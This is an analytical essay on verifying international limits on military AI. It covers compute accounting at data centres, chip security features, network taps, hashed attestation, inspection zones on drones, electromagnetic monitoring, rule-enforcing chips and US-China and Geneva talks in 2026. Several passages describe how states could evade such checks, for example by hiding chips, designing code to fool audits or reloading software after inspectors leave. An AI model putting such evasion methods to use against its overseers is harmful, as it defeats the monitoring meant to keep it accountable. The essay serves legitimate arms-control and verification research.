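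Running a finished model takes far less compute than training it. Suppose inspectors can account for 99.9 percent of the work done at a site with 100,000 chips. The missing 0.1 percent equals 100 chips working full time. Training the large model on those 100 chips would take 79 years, but the same chips could run 100 copies of a small model that fits on one chip, each ranking targets or steering a drone. Counting compute is therefore a much better check on developing models than on using them.

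Even for development, the check weakens over time. If better algorithms cut the computing needed for training tenfold, the hidden 1,000 chips could finish in about 290 days. A state could also copy or download someone else's model and adapt it with a little further training, which inspectors looking for large training runs would miss.

### Six layers of checks on data centres

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, set out a scheme for checking rules on work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months. Inspectors would have to confirm that each state had described its declared work truthfully. They would also have to establish that it was doing no undeclared work, either in data centres they knew about or in hidden ones. The scheme has six layers:

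| Layer | Evidence it could give | Main doubts |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the AI chips | Logs of the models, data and code that the chips ran | A rival may not trust the supplier; some chips may need replacing |
| Taps on the network between chips | The data passing between chips fit the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors, with a separate computer to repeat some of the work | The declared jobs are reproducible and add up to the site's total computing | A state might design code and data to fool the check |
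| Whistleblower programmes | False declarations and secret sites | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Hidden data centres and stolen or intercepted records | Other states can't easily check it |

Baker and colleagues argue that a full version of each layer could verify compliance on its own, so a cheating state would have to defeat all six. They also expect that states could get around the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. The three layers that rely on people could start sooner, but they would be hardest to use in a state that punishes whistleblowers and controls who speaks to foreigners.

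A network tap is useless in a building that inspectors don't know about. Proving that no secret site exists is much harder than showing what a declared site does, so inspectors would also need to track chips from the factory. Accounting for more of a country's chips would leave fewer for any secret programme.

Harack and colleagues propose a way to check the declared work without exposing it. While a data centre runs, its hardware produces hashes of the models, code and data, and the rival receives only the hashes. Later, the owner loads the original files into a neutral data centre that both states have built and guard together. A computer there confirms that the files match the hashes, runs the agreed tests and releases only the results. The owner could insist on a delay of months, so that anything that leaked would be out of date.

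They estimate that a crash programme could cover a few important data centres in about a year, and that wider coverage would take one to three years of intense work. They are less sure that anyone can build the neutral data centre, since both states would have to monitor it closely without being able to steal from it. They expect rules on computing in data centres to become verifiable with five years of serious effort, but they expect only "limited" verifiability for rules on AI weapons.

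### Inspecting a weapon

*AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes an inspection scheme meant to reduce what a weapon's owner has to reveal. Suppose two states agree that only a person may fire a drone's missiles. They open the weapon-release system, called a verification zone, to inspectors. The operating system, fuel management and anything secret go into quarantine zones, which stay closed to inspectors and are assumed to contain AI.

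The inspectors then trace every route by which a command can reach the weapon-release system. If a route starts in a quarantine zone, they cannot rule out AI control. The owner can solve this by disconnecting that zone from the weapon-release system or by putting a checkpoint between them whose code the foreign inspectors may read. The checkpoint could let a navigation model pass along coordinates while blocking any firing command from that model.

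This could support the claim that no AI on board can fire the weapon, but it would not show that a person decides to fire. Harack and colleagues point out that an automated system elsewhere could send the command by radio, and an inspector who traced the command to the drone's antenna would have only the owner's word about who or what sent it. The limit would still have some military value, because an enemy could prevent the drone from firing by jamming the link.

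Mittelsteadt expects that many existing weapons would need substantial redesign because their parts are too closely connected to divide into zones. More than 20 years after joining the Chemical Weapons Convention, the United States was still making the changes the treaty required. As a quicker check, Mittelsteadt also suggests opening the weapon to look for specialized AI chips. This exposes fewer secrets than reading code, but ordinary processors can run small models, so finding no AI chip in a small drone is only weak evidence that it doesn't use AI.

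Harack and colleagues consider four claims that a state might try to prove about a weapon:

| Claim | How the state could support it | Main doubts |
|---|---|---|
| The AI cannot reach certain functions, such as firing | Show a neutral inspector the hardware design, then the devices themselves | Inspection exposes the design; a remote machine could send the command |
| The device is too weak for full autonomy | Show the limits of its processor, memory or power supply | Inspection exposes the design |
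| The device contains an approved model | Test the model, load it under joint supervision and check its fingerprint later | Nobody is known to have built the necessary hardware |
| The weapon followed the rules in use | Keep tamper-evident logs for a neutral body to examine afterwards | Legal rules are hard to turn into automatic checks, and human reviewers would learn military secrets |

The claim about weak hardware would also need regular review. As developers make smaller models more capable, a processor that was too weak for autonomy when the states signed could become strong enough without any change to the drone's hardware.

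Logging would require the least new technology, and it is the only one of these methods that records what happened in a war. A state could send out hashes of its logs during the fighting and reveal the logs years later, when their contents were less sensitive. This check would come too late to stop a violation, but it might discourage one.

### Software that changes after the inspectors leave

After any of the weapon inspections described so far, the owner could load new software the next day. Mittelsteadt's simplest reply is to hash the approved code during one inspection and check that the hash matches at the next. A small device on the weapon could also compute the hash at intervals and broadcast it. But broadcasting may reveal a drone's position, and both states would have to trust that the device hashes the code actually in use.

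Another proposal uses the faint electromagnetic radiation, known as Van Eck radiation, that electronics give off as they process code. A sensor on an inspected drone could learn the normal radiation patterns and report any unfamiliar one. In research funded by DARPA, a similar technique detected malicious software more than 99 percent of the time.

This is the closest proposal to the INF neutron measurement, but it can show only that something has changed since the inspection, not whether an AI controls the missiles. Mittelsteadt warns that ageing circuits, power lines and radar jamming could alter the signal. The sensor also might not detect new weights. If a technician replaced one model with another of the same design, the chip would do the same kinds of multiplication with different numbers and might emit much the same radiation.

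Harack and colleagues discuss a stricter arrangement, in which hardware permanently ties one approved model to one device. No such hardware exists yet. It would also rule out legitimate updates, and an army whose drones are failing because the enemy has changed its jamming will not wait for a treaty body to approve a fix.

### Chips that enforce rules

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes building the checks into the hardware. The proposed device, called a flexHEG, puts a small "guarantee processor" beside an AI chip inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. A milder version reports what the chip has done, which a state could use to support claims about its past activity. A stricter version also blocks work that breaks the agreed rules, so a state could use it to make promises about what it will do.

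Rival states would first have to trust the guarantee processor. They could design it together and make each side justify every choice, which would make a weakness harder to hide. Or each bloc could supply its own processor, and the device would lock if the two disagreed. Neither bloc could then secretly permit forbidden work, but either could disable the other's chips by deliberately making its own processor disagree.

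They would also have to trust the factory. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing a random one in every 1,000 finished devices in great detail. If a cheat slips in *n* tampered devices, the chance that testers pick at least one is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

The chance of finding at least one tampered device is about 63 percent if there are 1,000 of them, but 0.1 percent if there is only one. The scheme would therefore be useful against a state that needs thousands of chips for a secret training run, but would offer almost no protection against a state that needs one chip to extract a protected model or run a weapon.

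Aarne and Petrie call the military use of enforcing chips "still quite speculative". Nobody has shown how to turn arms-control promises into rules that a chip can check, or how to stop an army from replacing the restricted chip with an ordinary one when war breaks out. They doubt that a chip could detect whether it was controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone was dropping packages or bombs. The reporting form has a simpler weakness, which is that a state can stop reporting whenever it likes, although its rival can then do the same.

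An army may reject verification that enforces limits, even if it works. Harack and colleagues recall that the United States once considered giving Pakistan technology for securing its nuclear weapons. Pakistan's government worried that the technology might let Washington block the weapons' use, and no method available at the time could show whether it would. The Department had a similar fear about Claude, even though Anthropic was an American company that the Department itself had chosen.

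### When civilian and military models look alike

A model that sorts satellite photographs for farmers can also find tanks. Fujimoto and Benz compare this problem with the one facing the Biological Weapons Convention, which still has no formal verification system after decades of negotiation. Much biological research has both peaceful and military uses, many private companies do it, and the necessary skills have spread around the world. Fujimoto and Benz expect military AI to be even harder to verify, because software is intangible and changes quickly.

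They reply that limits on computing should apply only to military systems. They suspect that computing power is more closely related to particular dangers in military AI than in AI generally, and propose research to find out. They may be right about large planning systems, but this seems doubtful for weapons, where a single chip may be enough.

It is better to restrict the function than the model. A rule that no machine may fire a missile without a person's order applies equally to civilian and military models, and inspectors can check the weapon's wiring and checkpoint for compliance. This approach doesn't help enforce a rule about who may build target-finding models, because a model that finds tanks may have come from a farming company.

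### Whether partial verification is worth having

Supporters of imperfect checks often cite Paul Nitze, a former deputy secretary of defense. In a passage Mittelsteadt quotes, Nitze argued that verification should catch any "militarily significant" violation early enough for the other side to respond and deny the violator any benefit. Imperfect checks may also deter cheating, because a state cannot be sure of escaping detection.

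Suppose a rival has 5,000 drones and inspectors open 60 chosen at random. If the rival has illegally rewired 250 of its drones, the inspectors have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If it has rewired only ten, the chance is about 11 percent, but ten drones would rarely decide a war. Nitze's standard works well here because inspectors are likely to detect violations large enough to matter.

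The standard works less well when the violation is in software, because the rival could keep all 5,000 drones legal until the inspectors left and then update them in an evening. It also fails when one violation is enough to do serious harm. A state would need only one AI system that could order a nuclear launch, and inspecting a sample of drones would not reveal it.

States have sometimes accepted treaties they could not verify. The great powers signed the Biological Weapons Convention partly because they doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. They thought chemical weapons were more useful in war, and waited decades to ban them, until they had a way to verify compliance. If governments believe that AI will decide wars, they will probably want a way to verify limits on it before agreeing to them, as they did with chemical weapons.

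### Proposals and talks in 2026

Fujimoto and Benz, of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, argued in June 2026 that AI researchers must take a leading role in military arms control. They want researchers to define which abilities a treaty should ban, work out how to measure them, and build tamper-resistant monitoring of military computing. They also call for research on cooperation between rival states' AI systems and on how officers might gradually lose control to machines.

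Diplomats can't write a verifiable ban without a way to measure what it prohibits, but researchers cannot make a government admit inspectors. Fujimoto and Benz acknowledge the political difficulty, noting that New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026. They concede that it may be too early for limits on military AI and see more immediate promise in confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps such as sharing information.

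The United States and China have so far kept to measures of that kind. In 2024 they agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that they agreed to new talks on AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. In September, after President Xi's visit to the White House, the United States announced a regular dialogue on "super intelligence" and a channel for reporting incidents. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) notes that these arrangements are not arms control because they include no means of verification or enforcement. A channel could still prevent a disaster if, for example, one side's drone malfunctioned near the other's ships and that side explained what had happened, but the other side would have no way to check the explanation.

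Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a narrower agreement, that AI should not launch major strikes on its own, and adds that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. Bessent's version would apply even when an AI model chooses which truck to repair first. The narrower version might not cover a strike on a single house. Inspectors could not begin work until the two governments agreed on which version they meant and what a person must do to count as "involved".

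Wider talks in Geneva also stopped short of a treaty when a five-day review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended on November 21 without opening negotiations on autonomous weapons. Løvold (2026) writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and left its legal status open. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to both American and Russian opposition. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *You cannot hold a machine accountable* that the 128 countries will keep talking until 2028. Because they decide by consensus, any one of them can block the result again.
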